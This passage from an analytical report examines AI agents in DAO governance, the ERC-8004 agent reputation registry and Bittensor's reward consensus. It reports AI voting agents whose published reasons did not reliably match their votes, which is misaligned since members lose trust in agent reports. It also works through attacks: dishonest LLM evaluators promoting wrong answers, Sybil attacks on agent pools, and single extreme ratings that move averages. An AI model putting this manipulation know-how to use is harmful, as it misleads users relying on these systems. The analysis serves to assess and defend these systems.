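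On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly. Jo compares this with 64 for a system that accepts a leader's answer with two thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. Jo did not run these two systems but assumed that the leader always has the worst answer that could still pass, which with nine workers is the fourth best under the two-thirds rule and the fifth best under the majority rule. A leader picked at random would often have a better answer, so the real advantage of DecentLLMs is probably smaller. Most of the workers were far weaker than evaluators such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the evaluators might have scored higher by answering the questions themselves.

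DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many agents were malicious. In the simulated leader-based systems, each malicious leader added another round of delay. A wait of nearly four minutes would be acceptable for an insurance claim but could be too slow for a lending contract when prices are falling.

The published scores for one question show how much the result depends on the evaluators' judgment. Eight honest evaluators and one dishonest one scored ten answers, and the system chose a correct answer with a combined score of 88.2. But a wrong answer came fourth with 83.0, ahead of two correct ones. One honest evaluator, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave the wrong answer 100 points and the winner 99.

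Jo then added more dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones. Each dishonest evaluator gave full marks to a malicious answer and none to the rest. The system withstood six of them but failed against seven. A plain average of the published totals would have withstood five, so in this case the more complicated method protected against only one more. Both methods did well because the malicious answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, and the honest evaluators gave it only about 23 points on average.

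A cleverer attacker would promote the plausible wrong answer that some honest evaluators rated highly. If the one dishonest evaluator in the original group had given that answer 100 points and every other answer 0, the wrong answer's median total would have been 85, compared with 84 for the best correct answers. The geometric median of the separate criteria might have given a different result, but scores this close leave little protection. Jo suggests having evaluators debate their scores when they differ widely, although a debate would also give dishonest evaluators a chance to influence the others' scores.

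## AI voters on past proposals and in working organisations

Researchers can test an AI voter cheaply, and without putting any money at risk, by giving it a DAO's past proposals and checking whether it picks the side that won. Letting AI vote in a working DAO is slower and the results are harder to measure, but it can show whether people use the agents and whether other members accept their votes.

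### A replay of 3,383 votes

Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, replayed 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. Just over half came from two of the eight, the exchange Balancer and a related service called Aura. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, software collected four kinds of information:

- the text, the options and the results of similar earlier proposals
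- comments on the DAO's forum, with a score for how favourable they were
- the course of the voting, including which option led in each quarter of the voting period
- changes in the price of the DAO's token and in the money deposited with its services

The instructions told the model to choose the option that would do most for the organization's long-term growth and to treat the running tally as only one piece of evidence.

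The agent picked the winning option on 92.5 percent of the proposals, compared with an average of 76.6 percent for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. Capponi and colleagues conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

The two averages are not directly comparable because the first counts every proposal once and the second counts every voter once, so someone who voted five times affects the human average as much as someone who voted 500 times. A breakdown by type of proposal allows a fairer comparison.

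| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters agreed with the result | Agent agreed with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For or against, asks for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| For or against, asks for no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, asks for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, asks for no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

Weighting each row by its number of proposals gives 88.1 percent for the human voters and 92.5 percent for the agent. This reduces the agent's lead from 16 percentage points to about 4. The agent did worse than the human voters on the last group.

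Most of the votes were also very lopsided, with the winning option receiving at least 98 percent of the voting power in three quarters of them. A program that supported every requested change without reading it would probably have scored well too, but Capponi and colleagues did not test one.

### Where the members disagreed

The agent did much worse on contested proposals, which Capponi and colleagues define as those where the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power. There were 156 of these, fewer than one in twenty proposals. The agent picked the winner on 54.2 percent of them, even though it could see how the voting was going. On the 118 with a choice between for and against, it was right 58.1 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

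Some of these proposals may not have been close. The winning option averaged only 37.4 percent of the voting power, which is possible in a for-or-against vote only if many members abstained or the data missed some votes. Capponi and colleagues write that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters under stricter tests, but they give no figure for human voters on the contested proposals.

The agent was not always wrong when it disagreed with the DAO's decision. On contested proposals, an average of 67 percent of voters sided with the agent, but they held only 45 percent of the voting power. The agent often sided with most voters against the largest token holders, and it loses marks for this because the test uses the DAO's decision as the right answer.

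Capponi and colleagues also ran the agent without forum discussions or running tallies. It still picked the winner on 91.7 percent of the proposals and changed its choice on only 134. If every change turned a miss into a match or the reverse, the extra information corrected about 80 choices and spoiled about 54. So the agent was not simply copying the tally, whereas Daikha and colleagues' program probably copied the network's decision. But the small difference between the two runs may only mean that most proposals were easy. The proposals' results were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in its training data.

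### Why agreement is a poor measure of a good vote

Capponi and colleagues checked whether the agent's choices were good as well as popular by looking at how markets moved within three days of each vote. In the largest group of proposals, the token's price rose after 45.9 percent of the decisions the agent supported and 45.7 percent of those the DAO made. They take such figures as a sign that the agent's votes are "economically valid".

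The figures can't support this conclusion. The agent and the DAO agreed on 99 percent of the proposals in that group, so the two percentages describe almost the same decisions. When they disagreed, the DAO carried out its own choice, so nobody can observe how the price would have moved under the agent's choice. The written summary also gives a range of 46 to 52 percent for the agent, which leaves out its worst group, proposals with several options and no requested change. For those proposals, prices rose after 32.0 percent of the agent's choices and 47.1 percent of the DAO's.

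Agreement with the majority is an even weaker test of whether an agent can represent a particular person, as Buterin's personal agents are meant to do. Suppose Dina votes with the winning side on 95 of 100 proposals and opposes the other five because she wants the DAO to keep larger reserves. An agent that always guessed the winner would match 95 percent of her votes without knowing anything about her, but miss all five votes where she disagreed with the majority.

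A better test would hide some of Dina's votes, predict them from the others and score the predictions for her dissenting votes separately. DAO-AI could not make such predictions because it received no information about individual members. It was also told to pursue the DAO's growth, and Dina might reasonably prefer something else.

### Seven million votes for small holders

Event Horizon, a project that runs shared pools of votes, built agents for individual people. The agents voted in the DAO of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for security. DAO members vote with a token called ARB.

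The project began without AI voters. In August 2024, Event Horizon's *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024) asked the DAO to lend a public pool the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year. Event Horizon argued that someone with $500 worth of ARB has no good reason to vote because so few tokens cannot affect the result. To give such people more power, the pool would let anyone who passed an identity check get a free Voter Pass and vote in its own poll. The winning option would receive all 7 million votes.

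People who did not vote thus left their share of the power to those who did. If 14 people voted, each had the weight of 500,000 ARB, and eight who agreed could direct the entire pool. Event Horizon expected this to attract more voters and so spread the power more widely.

The DAO approved the plan and kept several ways to limit the risk. It still owned the tokens and could recall them with only a poll of ARB holders. A five-member committee, including one member from Event Horizon, could turn the pool's vote into an abstention if three members agreed. In an earlier version of the plan, Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, the pool's poll closed 24 hours before the DAO's vote to give the committee time to act. The approved plan also paid 200,000 ARB to the team and 125,000 ARB to the committee, worth roughly $160,000 in total at the time.

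### From 15 people to 150 agents

Few people voted. Event Horizon (2024) reported an average of about 7 voters before it received the tokens, 15 in October 2024 and 18 that December. By then 610 people held a Voter Pass, so about 3 percent of them were voting. Event Horizon's *The mission*, a report from about halfway through the year, gave an average of 10 to 15 voters over the first six months. The team had estimated a few thousand and called the result "not good".

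After dozens of calls with users, the team decided that it had solved only half of the problem, because the pool gave people a reason to vote but didn't reduce the work involved. A conscientious voter still had to read long forum threads, join video calls and vote twice on many proposals, once in a preliminary poll and once on the blockchain.

Event Horizon therefore gave each user an AI agent. The user answered a few questions in less than two minutes, and the agent then voted on every proposal until told otherwise. It wrote a reason for each vote and could show the user how it planned to vote. Users could override it by telling it how to vote. The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks.

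The two numbers measure different things, because the ten people had each chosen to vote on a particular proposal, while the 150 had set up an agent once and might never have heard of the proposal. Event Horizon counted 79 votes for and 17 against a plan to fund small projects, and it said a handful of the 17 resulted from outside instructions. Agents probably cast most of the others on their own.

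The agents may also have been too similar. In a survey before a vote on lowering the DAO's minimum turnout, 178 of 191 supported the change. This could reflect real agreement among the users, but Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]* later named the agents' similarity as one of the method's greatest limits. The team had found that different instructions produced only subtle differences in reasoning, and that stronger differences would require training the models further.

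The published reasons did not reliably reflect the votes either. Before the surge in agents, the pool voted against a plan to invest part of the DAO's treasury. Yet Event Horizon's summary of the nine voters' reasons lists four who favoured a more diverse treasury and only two objections, so a member would have needed the ballots to check the result.

### An attack on the pool

Shortly before the switch, a Sybil attack hit the pool, and about 30 votes came in. Event Horizon blamed an identity check that was too easy to pass. The team suspected one of the DAO's delegates of wanting only to cause trouble.

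Event Horizon's response gave the organizers considerable power over voters. In its update on the switch to agents, the team planned to track IP addresses, block services that hide them, compare users' conversations with their agents for suspicious similarities, and freeze groups of agents. Users could appeal in public. The team accepted that this made the pool more centralized but argued that access was "a free privilege and not a right", since nobody had paid for the votes.

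It also argued that every honest agent made an attack harder, because an attacker would need more fake agents to outvote them. This is true when the honest agents mostly agree, but if they split 80 to 70, 11 fake agents on the losing side could redirect all 7 million votes. If the votes were divided in proportion to the poll, the same 11 agents would move only about 250,000. Event Horizon later listed this change among its planned improvements.

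As a further safeguard, the team offered to have the pool abstain from contentious votes it was likely to decide. This limited the harm a captured pool could do, but it also removed most of the benefit. The DAO had lent the tokens to give small holders a meaningful voice, and the pool would now abstain when their votes were likely to change the outcome.

### The case for letting agents vote

Event Horizon's main argument was that a vote should be judged by whether it expresses the user's wishes, regardless of who casts it. The team thought 1,000 agents that represent their users with 95 percent accuracy were clearly better than 10 people who vote for themselves.

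An example partly supports this. Suppose that 1,000 users would split 540 to 460 in favour of a proposal if they all had time to study it. If each user has an AI agent that votes for them and errs independently 5 percent of the time, the agents will vote about 536 to 464 and almost certainly reach the result the users would have reached. Ten users chosen at random would produce a majority in favour only about 48 percent of the time, because such a small sample often produces a tie or the opposite result.

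But suppose the agents share a model, and a misleading sentence makes 50 supporters' agents vote against the proposal. The agents are still 95 percent accurate, but the proposal fails by 490 votes to 510. The argument therefore depends on errors being independent as well as rare, and Event Horizon's agents were fairly similar to one another.

The 95 percent figure was also hypothetical. Event Horizon planned to ask users afterwards whether they agreed with their agents' votes, which would have been a useful check. It also proposed to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, but that is much weaker evidence because people also leave an agent running when they forget about it.

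DonOfDAOs, one of the founders, wrote in *DonOfDAOs Delegate Thread* that Event Horizon had mobilized more than $500 million of voting power across about 700 proposals at nine DAOs. This total can make the experiment look larger than it was because it counts the same tokens again at every vote. For example, 7 million ARB at 50 cents each are worth $3.5 million, but voting with them on 20 proposals adds $70 million to the total.

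Shreves writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* that Event Horizon's AI agents processed more than $204 million in votes. But Event Horizon had already reported $204 million in October 2024, when people were still doing the voting. It first mentioned the idea of AI voting agents to the DAO in December.

### How the DAO took its votes back

In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* challenged the arrangement. L2BEAT, a DAO delegate, had supported the original plan as an experiment in bringing more people into governance, but wrote that this had not happened and that AI voting went beyond what the DAO had approved. By then the pool was the DAO's 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the borrowed tokens.

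L2BEAT offered members three choices: accept the change and leave the 7 million ARB in place, accept it but cut the amount to 100,000 ARB, or end the project and return all the tokens to the treasury. L2BEAT thought 100,000 ARB would keep the pool a meaningful delegate without letting it swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal and left the size of the cut to the other delegates.

Some members thought the cut was too large. One asked for options of 500,000 and 1 million ARB. Another disliked the agents but wanted to keep all 7 million votes in use, because the DAO was already struggling to reach its quorum, the minimum turnout for a valid decision. Event Horizon replied that supporting quorum was one of the pool's functions. This benefit is doubtful because a quorum is meant to show that enough members care about a decision, and agents that vote on everything can meet it even when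 few members are paying attention.

Members chose the cut to 100,000. According to *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the group holding the tokens for the DAO then began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. One delegate who voted for the cut complained that the DAO had approved broader participation by people, not an AI experiment, but admitted that the DAO had never set clear measures of success. GFX Labs (2025), another delegate, recommended the cut because the pool had failed to bring in small holders. It supported further tests of AI voting and noted that the DAO could restore the votes if the tests went well.

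None of these objections rested on evidence that the agents had voted badly. The technical failure Event Horizon reported, the weak identity check, came before voting moved fully to agents. Human turnout had fallen far short of the estimate, and the DAO had not agreed to replace human voters with AI. The DAO could reverse the arrangement fairly easily because it had kept ownership of the tokens and required only a simple poll to recall them.

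The final 100,000 ARB took longer to return. Shreves writes that the delegation expired around September 2025 and that the community declined to renew it. But Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) shows that the tokens returned to the treasury only between April and June 2026, more than six months after the one-year term ended. Someone had to act on the proposal's expiry date to remove the votes, and in the meantime the DAO had dissolved the group that held the tokens and transferred the tokens to the Arbitrum Foundation.

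The pool stayed active for at least part of that time. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025), a page from an app that displays DAO votes, shows 385 votes spread over six candidates in a poll on a council election in November and December 2025. The leader had 39.5 percent, so voters in the pool could differ when choosing between people. Goverland's *[ARBITRUM] Improvements to the Arbitrum Audit Program* (2026) shows no votes in a poll in April 2026, though the app's records may be incomplete.

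### What delegates wanted instead

After L2BEAT's challenge, Event Horizon collected requests for tools that would help human delegates. L2BEAT asked for models that imitate leading delegates, so that proposal writers could see likely objections before a vote. Other ideas included personal news digests, suggested measures of success for new projects, and automatic reports on whether grant recipients had kept their promises.

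Several delegates were comfortable with AI as an assistant but not as a voter. In *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, one group said translation was a good use of AI, but warned that nobody yet knew all the ways to attack a language model that held significant voting power. The group also doubted that small holders would add much to the DAO if they passively left their decisions to agents.

Others worried about relying on a single company. A developer from x23.ai, which also made governance tools, suggested that Arbitrum lend votes to several providers and compare their agents over time. Event Horizon answered that its proposal concerned only its own products and that anyone could start a separate programme. When somebody asked how to recognize a good AI delegate, the x23.ai developer suggested judging it by participation, contribution and alignment with Arbitrum's mission. An agent can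 get perfect participation by voting on everything, so the comparison would have depended on the other two criteria, which are much harder to measure.

### Tools that closed and tools that survived

An assistant that only summarizes proposals avoids most of the dispute over authority because people still vote, but somebody has to pay for it. Shreves compares what happened to several projects.

| Project | What AI did | What happened | How it was funded |
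|---|---|---|---|
| Event Horizon on Arbitrum | Summarized proposals, then also voted for users | The DAO withdrew most of the votes in 2025 and the rest in 2026 | A grant from the DAO |
| x23.ai | Summarized proposals and tracked delegates at 29 DAOs | It closed in September 2025 | A startup that had issued its own token |
| GovGPT | Helped members of Optimism, a network similar to Arbitrum, to follow proposals | It remained available as open-source software | A single grant to a company with other paying clients |

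x23.ai closed because it failed as a business. According to Shreves, the company said it wanted to focus on products with "clearer, repeatable value and healthier unit economics". This implies that too few customers would pay enough for the summaries, but it is weak evidence about whether the summaries were accurate. GovGPT's survival is equally weak evidence of quality, because its maker had other income and could afford to keep it online.

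Ordinary governance software had the same trouble. Tally, a voting platform that served more than 500 organizations, closed in March 2026. Polkassembly, the main discussion and voting site for the Polkadot network, went into archive mode after a vote to fund it failed. Shreves blames the difficulty of charging for a public good and slow sales to customers that must vote before signing a contract, and better AI would not remove either obstacle.

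NEAR instead funds its voting system, House of Stake, with newly issued NEAR tokens equal to 0.5 percent of the supply each year. NEAR could use this system to put its AI roadmap into practice. Shreves dates the launch of House of Stake to late 2025 and calls it a credible live experiment in introducing AI gradually. He describes its funding but doesn't say how many AI delegates there are or how many votes they have cast. His account is therefore evidence that NEAR has a working, funded voting system, but not that AI has begun to vote in it.

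Shreves recommends both secure funding of this kind and temporary grants that end unless members renew them. These recommendations conflict, because automatic funding would have protected x23.ai from a shortage of customers but could also keep an AI voting programme running after members had stopped wanting it. A DAO could do both by paying for the software permanently but lending it votes for a fixed period. A smart contract would return the votes on the last day unless members voted to renew.

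## Measurements of trust scores in use

Trust scores are already in use outside simulations. Every rating on a public blockchain leaves a permanent record, so researchers can see who rated whom, how often and at what cost. But they have to infer which raters are dishonest, because the raters aren't labeled as they are in a simulation.

The most detailed counts are for ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can list an AI agent and almost anyone can rate it. Bittensor, a network that pays for AI services, instead gives more weight to raters with more money at stake.

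### How ERC-8004 lists and rates agents

Suppose Ben's AI agent wants to buy a translation from an agent it has never dealt with. To help it decide, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries, each run by a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. In the version now in use, a rating is a number with up to two labels, called tags, and an optional link to evidence.
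- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having another computer repeat the job.

An owner can sell an agent's identity, and the ratings go with it. A buyer can therefore acquire a good record without earning it.

The rules for ratings became looser before the launch. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required a score from 0 to 100 and let clients rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission, which the agent was expected to give when it accepted a job. The draft warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. In a forum thread also called *ERC-8004*, one group of users asked to have both requirements removed, arguing that the permission discouraged feedback without stopping fake accounts.

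The version that went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026 has neither requirement. Any account can rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorized operators. The *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows that ratings can be negative and can have decimals.

Strangers can now lower an agent's score, which the old rule would have prevented. Even under that rule, an owner could have authorized fake clients to praise an agent, and an agent could have refused permission to likely critics.

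### What the registries contained

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to May 13, 2026 on Ethereum and on two networks with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They found no working validation registry on any of the three, so the system offered ratings to Ben's agent but no independent checks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
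|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
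| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The total of 173,473 registrations is a poor guide to how many agents exist. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a file. The study's abstract calls the remaining few agents' services "live", but the researchers checked only whether the file declared a service, so the share of working agents may be even lower. A single description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", accounted for 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

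Mass registration can be honest. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses, as a company might do for its customers. Software could also hide empty entries from users. It is harder to explain why reviewers rated 11,800 agents on Base that had no link to a file saying what they did or how to reach them.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reached a similar result in a separate count. It found that about 95 percent of agents on Ethereum had no recorded clients by June 9, 2026, and that agents rarely rated one another. Most ratings came from ordinary accounts, which OB-David takes as a sign that people still drive the system. But AI agents can use ordinary accounts too, so the records are not enough to tell whether a person or an agent gave a rating. The records also leave out any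 dealings that agents did not record on the blockchain.

### One rating that moves an average

The registry does not define a scale for ratings. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists examples in which a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 both become 560, and a success rate of 89 percent becomes 89. The average of the three, 403, is meaningless because the values have different units.

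Users can filter ratings by tag, but reviewers may use the same tag differently. On Ethereum, 19 ratings with the tag "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

A missing upper limit also makes an average easy to manipulate. If an agent has ten ratings of 80 and someone adds one of 10,000, the mean becomes

(10 × 80 + 10,000)/11 ≈ 982.

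The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is still 80. More generally, an attacker can move the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to any target *t* by adding a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*.

The attacker would submit a rating of 190 to raise the agent's score from 80 to a believable 90, or −800 to lower it to 0. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to 0.

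Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would prevent this, but not an attack with many ratings. Suppose the attacker adds ratings of 100 to the ten honest ratings of 80:

| Fake ratings of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 80 |
| 11 | 90.5 | 100 |

The median resists the attack as long as honest ratings are in the majority, but once they lose it, the median fails more completely than the mean. Eleven ratings on Base cost about three cents, and most agents need fewer because they have few ratings already. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the typical agent whose ratings appear to use a 0–100 scale would need a single extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

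These attacks work only if the user's software counts the attacker's ratings. The registry's summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to include, and the specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. A user with a good list of reviewers is therefore safe. But the services meant to rate reviewers did not yet exist, according to Xiong and colleagues, and Ben's agent would have no obvious way to build such a list itself.

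There was also little money to steal. Agents on Base that had received traceable payments had taken in a median of 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of a fake rating. The study did not examine whether manipulation had caused anyone to lose money.

### How the study flagged reviewers, and how it could be wrong

Every new account needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent it to each reviewer. If wallet A funded wallet B and B funded wallet C, they put all three in one family. They also merged families that shared an address on different networks. They flagged reviewers who shared a funding source.

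This method can wrongly flag honest people. Exchange customers often fund a new wallet with a withdrawal from the exchange's own wallet, so two strangers' wallets could appear to share a funder. The study excluded smart contracts as funders but does not mention excluding exchanges, whose wallets are often ordinary accounts. Companies that give new users a little money for fees could create the same false link.

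The flagging rule can also miss coordinated accounts. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents, for a total of 800 ratings. Afterwards, 79 of the wallets did nothing. The researchers identified the group by tracing the contract to its operator, a step the flagging rule did not include.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on that network. Almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they submitted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Independent customers are unlikely to have done this. The evidence is weaker for Ethereum as a whole, where reviewers left an average of five ratings each and shared funding may be the only evidence against many of them.

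Coordinated ratings are also not necessarily deceptive. The later draft of the standard mentioned "agent watch tower" services, which would rate agents repeatedly, and such a service might well use several wallets. On Ethereum, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered scores by a median of 11 points for agents that still had other ratings, as would be expected if the reviewers mainly wanted to promote agents. On BNB Smart Chain, it raised scores by 9 points. The flagged accounts there may have been sabotaging agents, testing software or generating activity for some other reason.

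Payment evidence did not settle whether flagged reviewers were genuine customers. Only 770 ratings on Base, or 0.6 percent, came with a claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers submitted 713 of them. Yet 668 of the 770 claimed proofs pointed to real payments into an escrow contract, so at least 611 ratings came from flagged reviewers and cited real payments. Fake customers may have made those payments, reviewers may have cited payments by others, or the flagging rule may have caught genuine customers.

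The table's last measure of damage depends on these flags. If many of them are wrong, fewer than 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base lack an honest rating. Almost no ratings come with evidence, and this finding does not depend on the flags. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings on each network had neither a claimed payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

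### Proposed repairs and the response

Xiong and colleagues recommend a shared test for whether an agent is active, so that software can hide empty registrations. They also suggest several changes to ratings, though each would still leave an attacker some options.

| Change | What it would prevent | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Give every tag a unit and a range | Averages that mix dollars with percentages, and single extreme ratings | Submit many ratings at the top of the range |
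| Use a median and limit each reviewer's influence | One wallet rating the same agent over and over, which happened up to 1,181 times on Base | Open more wallets |
| Require proof of a payment or a task | Ratings from accounts that have never dealt with anyone | Pay an agent they own and recover the money, less fees |
| Make influence more expensive when more money depends on a score | Attacks on valuable agents for a fraction of a cent | Attack whenever the gain exceeds the cost |
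| Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity | Many wallets with one obvious funder | Fund each wallet separately, if identity checks are optional |

Together, the changes would make an attack much more expensive, but they would also raise the cost of honest reviews. Reviewers may not be willing to put down a deposit to review an agent with only 70 cents of income.

The researchers sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving its comments. They do not quote the team's reply, but the specification describes the registry as a minimal base that makes ratings public and leaves scoring and protection against fake accounts to other services. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves most of the difficult work to unproven services. In October 2026, *AgentValve* (2026) still described ERC-8004 as a proposed standard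 and cited the same measurements as a reason not to rely directly on its ratings.

Other proposals leave the registry unchanged and add a layer on top. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's scores from several networks. It would halve the score of an agent with one rating and remove the discount at 1,024 ratings. At the median cost on Base, 1,024 fake ratings would total $2.76. TAP would also add penalties that follow an agent across networks, although somebody would have to decide when to apply them.

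A contributor to the *ERC-8004* forum thread suggested marking a score as low-confidence unless it comes from more than ten distinct reviewers and the number of reviewers is more than 30 percent of the number of ratings. This would alert Ben's agent to a perfect score from three reviewers, but eleven new wallets that submitted one rating each would pass both tests.

*AgentValve* instead limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to any group of accounts. It requires a trusted starting point, as do the max-flow scores that Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not rule out.

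### Bittensor: ratings weighted by money

New accounts on Bittensor, however many there are, have no influence unless somebody backs them with money. The network consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI service, such as answering questions. Miners provide the service, and validators test it and rate the miners. The combined ratings determine how the network distributes new tokens, called TAO. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) gives the split as 41 percent to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the subnet's creator.

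The rule for combining ratings, called Yuma Consensus, limits the effect of unusually high ones. Let *s*ᵢ be validator *i*'s share of the stake and *w*ᵢⱼ its rating of miner *j*, with each validator's ratings adding up to 1. The rule finds the stake-weighted median rating *c*ⱼ, reduces any higher rating to that level, and adds up the results:

*R*ⱼ = *s*₁ min(*w*₁ⱼ, *c*ⱼ) + *s*₂ min(*w*₂ⱼ, *c*ⱼ) + …

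Each miner receives a share of the miners' tokens in proportion to *R*ⱼ.

Suppose that three validators rate two miners, and that Validator C secretly owns Miner Y.

| Validator | Share of stake | Rating of Miner X | Rating of Miner Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 35% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 1 |

The stake-weighted medians are 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y, so C's rating of Y counts as 0.3. X gets 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.525, and Y gets 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26. Miner Y therefore receives 33 percent of the payment. It would receive 43.5 percent with a plain weighted average and about 25 percent without C's ratings, so the rule only partly removes the benefit of cheating.

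The rule fails if C holds more than half of the stake. At 55 percent, for example, C's ratings become the medians, so the rule reduces every rating of X to 0 and Y receives the entire payment.

The number of wallets needed for a majority is therefore an important measure. Lui and Sun examined daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets were enough for a 51 percent majority. Stake was usually less concentrated in older subnets and in those with more participants.

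These percentages include miners, who need little stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent still held about 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. Wallets also do not correspond exactly to people, because one owner may control several wallets, and a large validator may hold stake that many people have lent it and could withdraw. The data end just before an upgrade in February 2025 that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so they do not describe the current network.

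### Whether Bittensor pays for quality

Lui and Sun also compared rewards with stake and with Bittensor's own performance scores. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance. They conclude that the network mainly rewards wealth.

That is fair for validators, whose influence depends on stake by design. The evidence for miners is weaker because the formula above does not include a miner's own stake. Miners who earn a lot may leave their earnings on deposit, in which case their rewards increase their stake. The performance score for miners, called "trust", also reflects how much validators agree about a miner, so a miner they all consider mediocre can have high trust and deserve low pay.

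A direct test would compare miners' income with their accuracy on tasks with known answers. Without one, researchers cannot conclude from the low correlation that Bittensor underpays good services, or from the high ratings that the services are good.

Validators also have a financial reason to agree with one another, since their reward depends partly on how close their ratings are to the stake-weighted median. This leads to "weight copying", in which a validator copies others' ratings to save the cost of testing. If validators holding most of the stake did this, a few validators' mistakes could become the consensus. Lui and Sun mention the problem but do not measure how common it is. Hiding ratings until everyone has submitted them, as GenLayer does with votes, would prevent validators from copying ratings from the current round, but they could still copy those from the previous round, which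 would work well when service quality changed slowly.

Lui and Sun propose tying rewards more closely to performance scores, but a higher reward for agreement could make copying more attractive. They would also cap each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile of wallet stakes. In their tests with past data, the cap increased the number of wallets needed for a majority. Large holders could avoid it by splitting their stake among several wallets, just as a DAO member can avoid a cap on votes per account.

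### Open ratings and undisclosed scores

A company could avoid fake reviews by calculating scores with a private AI model and keeping its inputs secret. Attackers would find it harder to know what to fake, although they could still create test accounts and see which scored well. An honest agent with a bad score would also be unable to tell which input was wrong or whether the model had made a mistake. Users blocked by wallet-screening services can have the same problem.

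A proposal on Ethereum's website, which Xia and colleagues list as ERC-8126, would have specialized providers check an agent's code, website and wallet, among other things, and calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. Only the holder of the agent's wallet could see the detailed results, so the owner could look for mistakes but everyone else would have to rely on the provider's summary. Providers would also produce zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a statement about data without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that a provider had applied its rules correctly, but not that the rules were good at identifying dangerous agents.

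Outsiders can examine ERC-8004 ratings. Xiong and colleagues could trace the 20 wallets behind most ratings on BNB Smart Chain because both the ratings and the wallets' funding were public. If someone fed false data to a private model, only the company running it might be able to find out, and it might choose not to publish the result. Researchers could still test such a model from outside by submitting agents with known histories and counting the wrong scores. They would need to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model, so the company would have to announce each change.

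## Incidents on live blockchains

Wallet-screening services check blockchain addresses for links to crime, and websites use the results to decide whom to admit. In August 2022, Aave's website used such a service and blocked people who had merely received unwanted money. This was one of four incidents in which users suffered after people relied on software to make or inform a decision.

The faults differed in kind. A fixed rule may be badly designed, a person may choose a wrong setting, or an AI model may misjudge a situation. Engineers can reproduce a faulty calculation, correct it and test the correction. A model's misjudgment is harder to correct because the model may respond differently to a slightly different case.

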